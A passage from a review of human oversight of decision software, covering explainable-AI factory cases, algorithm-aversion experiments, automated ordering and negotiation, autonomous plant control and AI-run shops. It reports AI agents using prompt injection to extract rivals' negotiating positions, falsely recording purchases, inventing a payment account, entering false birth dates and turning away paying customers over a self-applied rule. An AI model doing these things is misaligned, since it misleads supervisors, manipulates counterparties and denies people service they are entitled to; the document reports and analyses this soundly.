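Hitachi ABB then used the method on a different transistor chip, whose low yield nobody could explain. The model pointed to two etching processes, and the engineers changed both. Yield loss fell by 51.3%. This time the company compared production from February to June 2020 with production in July and August, and it kept no group of wafers on the old processes. The fall is too large to be ordinary variation between batches, and it lasted to the end of the study, but the 51.3% also includes the effect of any other change that summer. The company had also picked this chip because its yield was low, so some recovery might have happened anyway.

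No group of engineers worked on the same problem without the Shapley values, so neither result measures how much the explanation itself contributed. The best evidence of its contribution is what other methods missed. For the first product, a linear model picked out one implantation measurement and left out etching entirely, and a decision tree wrongly ruled out one of the worst etching machines. For the second, the company's usual tools, which combined correlations with expert knowledge, had not found the two etching processes.

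A simpler method might have worked. Among the 240 batches kept back for testing, those that went through both of the best machines scored 22.7 points higher on average than the rest. A table of average yield by machine for each of the 200 processes might have revealed differences that large, and any quality department could make one. The table would be less useful where a machine lowers yield only in combination with another, since neither machine's average may then look unusual.

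Senoner and colleagues point out that the method also misses any fault that never varies. If an oven always runs at the wrong temperature, the records contain no good batches to compare with the bad ones, so the method attributes no effect to temperature. A factory has to change the temperature deliberately to discover the problem. The method is also likely to work less well where much of the work is manual, or where defects come from unmeasured supplier material.

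### Etching at an unnamed chipmaker and moulding in Korea

*AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2022), a paper by IBM researchers, describes a similar case much more briefly. A semiconductor manufacturer wanted to estimate chip quality during etching because the standard measuring tools cost millions of dollars and could take several days. The engineers also wanted to know how to improve the process, and asked for a small decision tree, which they were comfortable reading. IBM improved the tree's performance by about 13% by using a more accurate neural network to help train it.

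The most important factors were certain pressures and acid concentrations, and the time since the last cleaning. An engineer began controlling some of these more tightly, and the number of wafers within specification rose by 1.3%. Arya and colleagues give no comparison group, number of wafers or time period, so the rise could have had other causes. IBM also sells a commercial version of the explanation software that the paper promotes. The case is still a useful contrast with Tapestry. The engineers wanted a model they could question, and questioning it did little harm because they were looking for something to adjust in the process, not deciding whether to follow a recommendation.

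A study of plastic car parts reports a much larger improvement on weaker evidence. In *Enhancing the Product Quality of the Injection Process Using eXplainable Artificial Intelligence*, Hong, Hong and colleagues (2025) used records of 7,990 windscreen mouldings that a factory made in October and November 2020. They kept the 16 factors that an operator can control, such as temperatures, pressures and screw speeds. They used Shapley values to identify the most important factors, then chose a recommended range for each from charts of how a model's prediction for each part changed with that factor. They report that the defect rate fell from 1.00% to 0.21% with one model and 0.13% with another.

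The validation used these existing records, so the lower rates don't show what would happen if a factory adopted the recommended ranges. Parts made at a certain pressure may have had fewer defects because the factory used that pressure with a better batch of plastic. The number of defects is also small. Even if all 7,990 parts had been made within the recommended ranges, a rate of 0.13% would mean only about ten defective parts, so a few more or fewer would change the rate considerably.

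The models also missed most of the defects. In the half of the data used for testing, each found 15 of the 40 defective parts and wrongly flagged 14 good ones. This gave an accuracy of 99.02%, but labeling every part good would have given 99.00%. Shapley values explain only a model's predictions, so the factor they rank first may have little to do with the defects the model missed.

### Accepting advice and testing causes

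Engineers at Hitachi ABB could be wrong about the Shapley values without doing much harm, because they tested the proposed change on 24 wafers before adopting it. A buyer or a store planner usually can't test a recommendation first, so if a factor display persuades a buyer to accept a bad one, the buyer will place the order.

The two uses also need different measures of success. Zara wanted managers to follow its software more often, which made sense because the pilot had already suggested that the software's prices earned more. Without such evidence, if people follow the software more after a company adds a display, they may only be over-relying on it. In a factory, it hardly matters whether engineers believe the ranking, as long as they will test it and count the chips that pass.

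The pump maker could use the same numbers in both ways. For the order from supplier A, the screen attributes 7 of the 28 percentage points to port congestion. The buyer has to choose a supplier today, and that figure helps only if the buyer can check it, for example by knowing that the port has just cleared its backlog. To find out whether the display improves such choices, the company would have to show it for a random half of the orders and compare the final costs of the two halves, including the cost of any stopped production lines.

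Over a year of orders, port congestion might also turn out to be the most important factor in the model. The shipping manager could test this by sending a random half of the company's shipments through another port and seeing whether fewer arrive late. The test would take a while, because each shipment gives one result, while six wafers give 372. If 20 of 100 shipments arrived late through the old port and 12 of 100 through the new one, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in eight. Recording how many days each shipment takes, instead of only whether it is late, would probably give a clear answer sooner.

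## Laboratory and simulation experiments

When a company changes its software, it usually changes several things at once, as Tapestry did, so it is hard to tell which one affected the staff. In a laboratory, researchers can give everyone the same advice and vary only whether they explain it. But the participants are usually students or online volunteers playing for a few dollars.

### Losing confidence after a mistake

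Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named the tendency in *Algorithm Aversion* and reported five experiments on it. In the first, 361 people at a Wharton School laboratory used application data, such as test scores and interview ratings, to predict how successful real MBA students had been compared with their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. Some people first made 15 practice predictions and saw how accurate they were, some saw how accurate the model was, some saw both, and some skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own predictions or the model's on ten more students, at $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the right answer.

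People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even though it would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own predictions. In another task, people ranked US states by number of airline passengers. Their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's, but seeing its results still made them less likely to choose it. Across the five experiments, people who saw both the human and the model results were among the least likely to choose the model, although 83% of them saw it do better.

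People also rated their confidence in the model and in their own predictions from 1 to 5. In the first experiment, those who had watched only the model rated their confidence in it at 2.49, compared with 3.04 among those who had skipped the practice. Confidence in their own predictions fell much less after people saw their own results, from 2.70 to 2.47, and that drop could be due to chance.

Part of the lost confidence was reasonable, because the researchers had described the model as sophisticated and people then saw it miss by about 23 percentiles on average. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) draws on earlier research to give inflated expectations as one explanation for algorithm aversion. But inflated expectations can't explain why people who saw both sets of results so often picked the less accurate one.

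In the last experiment, people chose between the model's predictions and another participant's. As before, seeing the model's results made them less willing to bet on it, but they were still more willing than people in the first experiment, who had to give up their own predictions to do so. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that aversion may be stronger among people whose forecasts an algorithm could replace, a group that includes many planners.

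Participants in these experiments had to rely on the model for every decision or not at all. A buyer with a human-in-the-loop system can follow the model on most orders and overrule it on a few, so the results are a better guide to whether people will adopt a system than to how they will use it.

### A small right to adjust

In a second paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) tested whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could change its predictions a little. Participants predicted 20 school students' percentiles on a mathematics test, and the researchers told them that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. The table gives the share who chose the model in two of the experiments.

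| What people could change if they chose the model | 288 people in a laboratory | 816 people online |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 47% |
| Every prediction, by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Every prediction, by up to 5 percentiles | – | 71% |
| Every prediction, by up to 2 percentiles | – | 68% |
| Any 10 of the 20 predictions, by any amount | 73% | – |

Nearly as many people chose to use the model when they could adjust its predictions by up to two percentiles as when they could adjust them by up to ten, even though two percentiles is very small compared with an average error of 17.5. People used only part of the adjustment they were allowed, moving the predictions by an average of 5.0 percentiles when the limit was ten and 1.3 when it was two. They did better than people who couldn't adjust the predictions, mainly because more of them used the model.

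In the airline task, people who could change ten of the 20 predictions by any amount chose the model about as often as those who could change every prediction by up to five ranks. But the first group made much larger changes and were no more accurate than people who could change nothing. A company that wants to limit overrides may therefore do better to cap the size of each override than the number of overrides.

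This advice assumes that the person has no information the model lacks. Letting people make small adjustments makes them more willing to use a model but gives them little power to correct it. Suppose the pump maker lets its buyer move the estimated 28% chance that supplier A will be late by up to two points. A buyer who has heard about the second furnace lowers it to 26%. That is still above the 25% at which A becomes the better choice, so the order goes to B and the company loses the $3,000 that the buyer's information was worth.

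Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the test with 280 people online who predicted hourly bicycle hire. Letting people adjust the model's predictions by up to 50 bicycles raised the share who chose the model from 51.1% to 73.9%. A third group saw every prediction and could change it freely. Their average error was 100 bicycles, lower than the 128 for people who had to use the model's predictions unchanged or not at all, but higher than the model's own error of about 80. Still, 68 people beat the model, and 67 of them had access to its predictions.

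### Explaining the model or showing its record

Bohlen and colleagues also came close to running the missing test, which would compare the same model with and without a factor display. Half the participants saw charts of how each of six factors, such as temperature and time of day, affected the model's predictions. Among participants who had to choose, 63.9% of those with the charts and 60.2% of those without them picked the model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People with the charts were off by an average of 109 bicycles, compared with 116 for those without them, and this difference could also be due to chance.

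The researchers estimate that they would have needed about 1,300 people to detect an effect this small reliably, so the charts may have helped slightly. Participants saw the charts only once, before they started, and the charts described the model in general. A display beside each order, such as "recent lateness +9.5, port congestion +7", might work better or worse.

An explanation can reduce the use of good advice if it makes the model look too simple. In *The risk of algorithm transparency*, Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues (2022) gave people identical advice but varied the algorithm behind it and whether they explained that algorithm. The idea came from a project with an equipment manufacturer, described in an earlier version of the paper (Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues, 2021). The company had explained its spare-parts software to planners in more than 80 country organisations, expecting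 them to follow its advice more. The planners said they liked the explanation, but nobody knew whether it had changed what they did.

In a survey of 450 students in an operations class, 94.9% said they would want to know how an algorithm worked. The students then chose which spare parts to stock within a weight limit, with advice from an algorithm. The algorithm ranked the parts by value per kilogram and took them from the top until it reached the limit. In these cases, that method gave the best possible selection. Students who were told how the algorithm worked followed its advice less often than students who weren't.

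In the main experiment, people forecast demand for ten products, saw an algorithm's forecasts, and could then revise their own. Such experiments measure use by the weight on advice:

**weight = (final forecast − first forecast) / (advice − first forecast)**

If a planner first forecasts 800 pumps, receives software advice of 1,000 and settles on 850, the planner has moved 50 of the 200 pumps toward the advice, giving it a weight of 25%. In earlier experiments that Haubitz and colleagues cite, people gave algorithms' advice a weight of 34% to 52%.

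Explaining a simple algorithm led people to give its advice less weight, while explaining a complex one led them to give it more. People who thought the algorithm too simple for the task gave its advice much less weight, but thinking it too complex made no significant difference. Differences in the quality of the advice might explain the result at Tapestry, but they can't here because the numbers were identical. People were judging the advice by how impressive its source sounded, even though the simulated demand had no trend or season, which is when a simple method is hardest to beat.

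A company with a simple model might therefore do better to show how well the model works. In *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues (2024) had 609 online participants manage a bread shop and decide each day how many loaves to order. For 30 days, most participants received a recommendation after making their own estimate and could switch to it.

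| What people learned about the software | Days they followed it | Trust at the end, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing specific | 45.2% | 4.09 |
| The reasoning behind its advice | 46.5% | 4.19 |
| How it calculates, step by step | 39.9% | 3.93 |
| Both of these | 35.7% | 4.33 |
| Its running profit, beside their own | 48.2% | 4.84 |

The full explanation clearly lowered use of the software, and the steps alone probably did too. Altintas and colleagues attribute this to computational overconfidence, in which people who can follow the calculation think they can do it better. Only 52 of the 609 participants earned more than the software. Showing the software's profit raised trust, but the small rise in use could be chance. The researchers recruited the group shown the profit four months after the others, so the comparison wasn't fully randomized.

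In the MBA experiment, by contrast, seeing the model's results made people avoid it. The results may differ because MBA participants saw one miss after another, while bread-shop managers saw a running total, in which single mistakes matter less and the advantage of a better method gradually becomes visible. If so, the pump maker's buyer should see what the model's advice would have cost over the past year, instead of a notice each time a recommended supplier delivers late.

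The bread-shop managers also rejected the advice more often when doing so lost them less profit. When demand stayed between 450 and 550 loaves, they followed it on 37.5% of days, and following it every day would have raised profits by 3%. When demand ranged from 50 to 950, they followed it on 48.3% of days, and following it every day would have raised profits by 27%. Yet the group facing the wider range trusted the software less at the end (3.82 against 4.82), probably because good advice often led to bad results. A company that measures trust with a questionnaire could therefore misjudge how often its managers follow the software's advice.

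### Blame and careless checking

People may also follow advice they doubt because of how their managers will react. theHRDIRECTOR's *Workers are being punished for ignoring AI advice* describes a laboratory experiment by Hossein Nikpayam, Mirko Kremer and Francis de Véricourt, in which managers paid lower bonuses to people who departed from an AI recommendation. According to TechRadar's article of the same title, managers did so even when the person had worked harder and made a better decision.

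In McLaughlin and Spiess's theory, a buyer who is certain about the second furnace can safely order from supplier A. But if the manager penalises every override, even a buyer who is certain will be penalised for ordering from A, and so has a reason to keep quiet about the furnace.

Reputation can also push people the other way, toward overriding the algorithm. In the theoretical model of *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024), a worker who never overrides the algorithm finds it hard to justify keeping the job. If only skilled workers overrode it, each override would prove skill, so less skilled workers would start doing it too, even when the algorithm was more likely to be right. Which pressure is stronger presumably depends on whether a company's managers see an override as a sign of expertise or as disobedience.

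Even a label can lead to over-reliance on AI. According to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Emma Wiles of Boston University and researchers at Boston Consulting Group gave about 1,200 managers, directors and executives identical documents and changed only the stated author. Managers checked the work less carefully when it supposedly came from an AI "employee" than when it supposedly came from AI software. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* that people were also more likely to blame AI "employees" for mistakes. A company that gives its AI purchasing agent a name and a place on the organisation chart may therefore weaken the approval step meant to control it.

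Reviewers may also miss errors in one direction more than in the other. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked education experts to review student work that came with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as either a person's or an AI's. When the score was too harsh, the experts' corrected marks were 22% further from the right mark under the AI label than under the human one. When it was too lenient, the label made no clear difference. A buyer might likewise accept an AI's unfairly low rating of a supplier but question the same rating from a colleague, though the experiment tested marking rather than purchasing.

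A better model can make people less careful. In an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, 181 professional recruiters judged the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes Ethan Mollick's summary that recruiters with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with a low-quality AI or none. Harvard D3, a research institute, attributes this to a weaker incentive to make an effort, as in Wharton's contracting paradox. But if an AI is much better than the recruiters, following it blindly might still be their best option, so the comparison should also include the AI working alone.

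### Comparing the pair with each partner alone

In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* reviews studies that compare decisions made by people, by AI, and by the two together. When an AI is more accurate than a person, its advice usually improves the person's decisions, but the two together often do worse than the AI alone. This pattern appears in medical diagnosis, baggage screening, face matching, sports betting and spotting fake reviews. The review cites a 2024 meta-analysis of human-AI combinations by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone in *Nature Human Behaviour*.

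Whether a human-AI pair counts as a success depends on what it is compared with. In one study of lung scans that the review describes, experienced radiologists were right about 60% of the time and an AI 80%. If they reached 72% together, that would be an improvement for a hospital that had relied on radiologists, but worse than using the AI alone.

It is hard for a doctor to improve on the AI alone, for the same reason as in the review formula. This AI reads 80 of every 100 scans correctly. If the doctor overturns 10% of those correct answers, that adds eight mistakes, so the doctor has to correct more than eight of the AI's 20 errors to improve on it.

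In-Mind offers three explanations: people feel a need to contribute, underestimate how good the AI is, and trust human judgement more. It recommends that the software show its confidence as low, medium or high, and list the kinds of cases it handles badly.

In most of these tasks, the person and the AI judge the same scan, photograph or text. The merchants in the car-parts trials had information from suppliers that wasn't in the data, so typical laboratory results probably understate what a well-informed buyer can add.

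### Formulas, language models and people ordering stock

A newer experiment on ordering stock found that people did improve on the software. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, combined three ways of deciding how much to order: a standard formula, a language model and a person. In each test case, a shop earns a margin on every unit it sells, pays to store what is left over, and loses the sale when it runs out. The score compares its profit with the margin it would earn by meeting all demand with no storage cost:

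**score = (margin × units sold − storage costs) / (margin × total demand)**

For example, if customers want 1,000 units with a margin of $4 each, and the shop sells 900 and pays $200 for storage, it earns $3,400 of a possible $4,000 and scores 0.85. A shop that loses money scores zero.

The formula sets a stock target and orders that amount minus what the shop already has or has ordered. If the target is 500 and the shop has 100 units on the shelf and 300 on the way, the formula orders 100. The researchers tested the formula and the language model on 1,320 cases, 720 with invented demand and 600 based on sales records from the clothing chain H&M. They then had 69 people in a classroom play three of the H&M cases, using a different arrangement for each.

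| Who sets the final order | Score in 1,320 cases | Score in the three classroom cases |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | 0.445 | 0.376 |
| Language model | 0.494 | – |
| Formula, using the language model's estimates | 0.501 | – |
| Language model, after seeing the formula's order | 0.538 | 0.482 |
| Person, after seeing the formula's order | – | 0.466 |
| Person, after seeing both recommendations and the language model's reasons | – | 0.534 |
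| Language model, with a person's guidance every four periods | – | 0.464 |

The formula and the language model had different strengths. When demand was steady, the formula scored 0.802 and the language model scored 0.653, partly because it treated random variation as a trend. When demand was rising, the formula scored 0.626 alone and 0.791 with the language model's estimates. The language model also hardly responded to costs. It had stock left over in 74% of periods when a lost sale cost the same as storing a unit for one period, and in 76% when a lost sale cost 19 times as much.

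In the classroom, people who set each order after seeing all the advice earned about 10% more than the language model alone or people with only the formula, whichever earned more. Occasional human guidance did no better than the language model alone. This supports a human in the loop over a human on the loop, at least for this software. Baek and colleagues note that a stronger model or a better way of giving guidance could narrow the gap or reverse it. The results above come from Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since surpassed.

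The profit figures leave out the cost of people's time. For a product that could earn at most $10,000, the person's contribution of 0.052 is worth about $520 before subtracting the cost of the time spent on every order.

An average gain could also come from sorting alone. If weak players copied the language model and strong players ignored it, the average would rise although nobody had done better than both the model and their own unaided play. No player faced the same case with and without the model's advice, so the researchers proved a minimum for the share of people who truly gained:

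**share who gain ≥ the largest value of Fₐ(t) − F_b(t)**

F_a(t) is the share of people who score t or less without the language model's advice and for whom the model alone also scores t or less. F_b(t) is the share who score t or less with the advice. If F_a(0.5) is 70% and F_b(0.5) is 30%, the advice must have lifted at least 40% of people above 0.5 when neither they nor the model scored that high alone.

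The estimated minimum was 60%, 30% and 36% in the three cases. Each comparison had only about 20 people per group, and groups that small can differ by 15 or 20 points by chance, so the two lower figures are less certain than they appear. The average person's gain was clear in only one case, and its estimate was slightly negative in the case where the language model did best alone.

The players had no private information, so they contributed by noticing what the language model had missed. They raised orders after a jump in demand, ordered fewer blazers in summer, and realised that some deliveries would never come. The formula kept counting lost deliveries as on their way, and the language model sometimes followed it. A company could fix this fault by writing off any order that is several weeks late, and the reviewer would then have less to add.

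### What students, short games and invented demand leave out

Students in these experiments have known the product for ten minutes and have no supplier to phone. Everything relevant is on the screen, so the experiments measure how well people use evidence that the software also has. They can't measure the value of information that only the buyer has, such as news that a supplier has a second furnace, even though such information is the main argument for a veto. They also can't reproduce the risk to a buyer's career, because losing part of a $5 bonus is much less serious than having to explain a stopped assembly line to the factory manager. Real consequences could make a buyer either more careful or more afraid to disagree.

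People's reliance on software can change even within an hour. In the bread-shop game, people facing very uncertain demand at first followed the software more often than people facing steady demand, by an estimated margin of more than 25 percentage points. The gap shrank by about one point per game day and was gone by day 30. The results of a ten-day game would have suggested that uncertainty makes people rely on software, and those of a longer game might have suggested the opposite. Planners use the same system for years and also learn which of its mistakes recur.

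Researchers who simulate demand choose how often things go wrong, and that choice can determine which method scores higher. In a third of the cases that Baek and colleagues built, one order in four never arrived. In those cases, the language model with the formula's advice scored 0.385, and the formula with the language model's estimates scored about 0.22. In the other cases, where deliveries were reliable, the formula with the language model's estimates did slightly better. If only a tenth of the cases had included lost orders, the two methods would have scored about the same overall.

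The simulated shops also had data on how many customers wanted a product after it sold out. Most real shops record only what they sell, so a period of empty shelves looks like weak demand. A manager who remembers turning customers away has information missing from the sales records, but this experiment gave people no chance to use such knowledge.

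## Companies that let software decide, and the limits they keep

Most managers in surveys want a person to make the final decision, but some companies have for years let software order stock, bargain with suppliers or run part of a plant. These companies still restrict what the software can do, and someone can usually stop it. Most reported results come from the companies themselves or from firms that sell the software. Successes are probably over-represented, because a company has little reason to announce a system it abandoned.

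### Amazon's automated ordering

Vendor managers at Amazon once decided how much of each product to buy. TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters* reports that the company first showed them its software's predictions as advice. In 2015, under a programme called Hands off the Wheel, it began having managers let the system act without them. Senior executives then set high targets for the share of staff actions that software should handle completely. The Los Angeles Times (2018), citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the programme covered demand forecasts, stock orders and price negotiations.

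Managers could still override the software. At first this was easy, and a manager who heard that a brand was planning an advertising campaign could raise the order. As the software proved accurate, Amazon discouraged such changes and required managers to justify them. Managers became reluctant to intervene. Amazon was also pushing for automation, so even a manager who knew about a campaign had some reason to leave the order alone.

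TheWrap credits the programme with making Amazon's retail division leaner and more efficient. Amazon's statement, printed in MH&L News' *Amazon's White-Collar Retail Managers Cede Power to the Machines*, was vaguer, mentioning standardised tools and organisational changes. Neither account compares results with and without overrides, as the car-parts trials did, so it is unclear how much useful information Amazon lost.

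One of Amazon's forecasting failures shows why somebody still has to watch such a system. The software was forecasting white socks badly, although demand for them should be easy to predict. According to TheWrap, a review of the inputs found 58,000 colour categories, a number inflated by misspellings and nonstandard spellings. Forecasts returned to normal after Amazon standardised the colours. A manager who corrected only the sock order would have left the fault in place for other products.

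### Automated negotiation with smaller suppliers

Walmart uses software from Pactum to negotiate with suppliers too small to get much of a buyer's time. In July 2026, Procurement Magazine reported that the software handled payment terms and price discounts. Walmart already buys from these suppliers, so a failed negotiation would presumably leave the old terms in place.

A company can also calculate in advance which terms it should accept. Suppose the pump maker normally pays supplier B's $46,000 after 60 days and lets software offer payment after 15 days in return for a discount. If the pump maker borrows at 8% a year, paying 45 days early costs it about $454. It can require the software to get a discount of at least 1%, or $460, so that early payment doesn't lose money.

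Pactum argued in Procurement Magazine in June 2026 that software should negotiate within defined rules and leave an auditable record, but that strategic suppliers and major contracts still need human judgement. It also argues that most other suppliers currently get no negotiation because procurement teams don't have the time.

The gains reported for Pactum's negotiation chatbot are hard to interpret because, if nobody had negotiated with these suppliers before, much of the saving may come from negotiating at all. Fortune (2021) quotes Pactum's co-founder as saying that a large customer like Walmart gained 2.8% to 6.8% in profitability from each deal. FOX Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* gives a later Pactum figure of 3% average savings in negotiations with 2,000 suppliers at once, and adds that about 75% of suppliers preferred the chatbot to a person.

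MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* compares automated negotiations with traditional ones. Walmart International gained at least 5% in additional value on more than $7 billion of spending, and the shipping company Maersk saved 7% to 8% on $1 billion a year. The automated negotiations in the article include Google's online auctions as well as chatbots. All these figures describe prices and terms, so they wouldn't show the defects or late deliveries that could follow if a supplier cut corners to afford a discount.

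By 2026 more companies were letting software negotiate. Pactum lists more than 50 large customers with $55 billion of spending. One of them, Honeywell, has run over 2,500 autonomous negotiations and improved its payment terms by 10%. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) names Vodafone as a user alongside Walmart and Maersk. It notes that the contracts the agents negotiate are binding, and warns that rules about what the agents may do still lag behind their use.

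PYMNTS also describes an MIT-led study of more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. One high-performing agent tricked opposing agents into revealing their private negotiating positions by using *prompt injection*, which means putting text in a message that another language model treats as an instruction. Suppose the pump maker's agent may pay up to $46 a casting and the supplier would accept $44. The fixed ceiling stops the agent from paying more than $46, but if the supplier's agent learns the ceiling, the pump maker may pay the full $46 and overpay by $2,000 on 1,000 castings.

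### Google's cooling and a chemical plant in Japan

Google gave AI direct control of cooling in its data centres partly because its operators asked for it. In 2016, the company began using AI to recommend cooling settings, which operators checked and applied, but they found that this took too much effort and supervision. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the system that replaced this arrangement. Every five minutes, the software reads thousands of sensors, predicts how different actions would affect energy use, and chooses those that use the least energy within its safety constraints.

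Several of the limits operate outside the model that makes the predictions:

- The software discards actions in which it has low confidence.
- It checks the remaining actions against a list of constraints that operators wrote.
- The data centre's local control system checks them again against its own constraints.
- If the AI still violates a constraint, the cooling switches automatically to a neutral state.
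- Operators can leave AI control at any time and return to the ordinary rules.

Google also kept the software within a narrower range of settings than it could have, giving up some savings for reliability. Even so, cooling efficiency went from 12% better than its historical level to about 30% better in nine months. Google measured this against its own past performance, not against similar data centres without the AI, so other improvements could have contributed.

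ENEOS Materials, which makes synthetic rubber, did something similar at its plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. Operators of a distillation tower adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Yokogawa, a maker of industrial control systems, used a simulator to train software to do this. Operators then spent six months reviewing the software's recommendations and entering by hand the ones they accepted, an ENEOS manager says in Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

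If the software recommended settings as often as operators used to change them, the plant had about 17,500 recommendations to judge in six months. A company that picks 20 suppliers a year would need nearly 900 years to collect as many. The engineers also trained the model further if its behaviour was hard to explain, so they used explanation to decide whether to automate, much as the draft Annex 22 uses factor attribution to check a model before approval.

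In early 2022 the software controlled the valves for 35 days without operators taking over, and all the product met its specification. Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant had formally adopted the software after a field test of almost a year. Rules limit what the software can do, and the plant kept its existing alarms and *interlocks*, which block unsafe actions automatically. Operators can also stop the software and return to ordinary control.

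A stop control is less useful if people are unsure when they may use it. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a plant employee recalls that during the 35 days several operators phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. The company could have told them beforehand that they didn't need permission.

To stop the software, a company also needs something that can take over. At Google, the ordinary rules take over. At ENEOS, operators would presumably have to adjust the valves by hand again. In Hydrocarbon Processing's *The Impact of AI on Industry* (2023), a Yokogawa vice president says that operators no longer needed to do anything. That saves work, but after four years of automatic operation some operators may have had little practice, which could make them a weaker fallback.

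ENEOS reports that the software cut steam use by about 40% compared with manual control. Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global article, and the safety checks were not fully independent either. The companies tested the model against Japanese government guidelines, but a manager from each company had sat on the committee that appears to have written them. The four years of routine use are more convincing than the 40% figure, since a plant would be unlikely to keep software that repeatedly caused trouble.

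Yokogawa has since installed similar software at a Saudi Aramco gas plant. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports initial savings of 10% to 15% in steam and in amine, a chemical used to clean the gas, and about 5% in electricity. Aramco was still evaluating the system in detail at the time. The "agents" in the title are narrow control programs trained on a simulator, not language models that can email a supplier.

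### Anthropic's office shop

A language model that runs a business makes a much wider range of decisions. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office, in an experiment called Project Vend. Claude chose what to stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers. Andon Labs, which tests AI systems, restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler.

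Anthropic found that the agent was good at locating suppliers of unusual products but bad at making money from them. It quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost and sold them at a loss. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had invented. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. Customers talked it into discounts, and it resumed offering discount codes within days of announcing that it would stop.

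In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and made several changes (*Project Vend*, 2025). The agent could always see what it had paid for its stock, and could collect a customer's money before ordering. One of the most effective changes was requiring it to research prices and delivery times before giving a quote. It then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. The agent had no way to pay for goods itself, so a human checked every purchase.

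Anthropic also tried having a second AI agent manage the first. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which also cost the shop revenue. It refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic notes that the two agents shared many blind spots because they used the same underlying model. Having one AI agent approve another's orders may therefore add hardly any scrutiny.

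Both agents were also ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. A spending cap would not have stopped this, since the contract was for only $260 of onions.

Anthropic says the results improved partly because its employees had begun to tire of asking for deals. When Anthropic let Wall Street Journal staff test the shop, they talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its inventory, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). Suppliers bargaining with the pump maker would have more to gain than employees asking for free snacks, and wouldn't tire of pressing for better terms.

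### Later shops and tests of readiness

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) concluded that the company's agents were "clearly not ready" to manage businesses by themselves. None had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from Andon Labs staff. In June 2026, co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune that he doubted humans could do much better at running the vending machine. He added that the agents do best in simple operations.

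Fortune's own test that month was closer to ordinary purchasing. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that about 25 journalists asked an Andon Labs agent to buy supplies for a conference. It refused to buy firearms, and a forged letter from the hotel didn't fool it. But when it had to handle dozens of requests at once, it lost track of several orders, recorded some items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything the night before. The supplies arrived just in time. The false records are the most worrying problem for a human on the loop, because a supervisor reading them would have seen nothing to correct.

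Andon Labs has also given an agent $100,000, a company card and a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco. The agent chooses the stock and prices. Early on, it ordered too many candles, according to the headline of an April Bloomberg article, *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). By September the shop's money was down to $60,000, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). An agent later received full operational authority over a café in Stockholm, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). The café had a more promising start, but that article covers only its first weeks.

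At least some decisions at these businesses have a human in the loop, although Petersson describes the businesses as having no human decision-makers. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that when the San Francisco agent recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. They had also prompted the agent to look up the attendance policy it had written months before. SFGate's reporter wrote that humans still had to "rubber stamp" the agent's decisions.

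The newest test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published on 5 December 2026, used much better models. Each of three models started five online businesses. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, adds that each business had $1,000, a bank account and a debit card. All 15 businesses lost money.

| Model | Sales by its five businesses | Average loss per business |
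|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first mainly by spending little. It also applied a 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. Gemini 4 Neon was too lax about rules and twice entered a false birth date on a sign-up form. The losses are weak evidence against the models, because most new businesses would lose money in their first 77 hours, when they pay for advertising and have no returning customers. The worst business lost $503, which was within the $1,000 limit.

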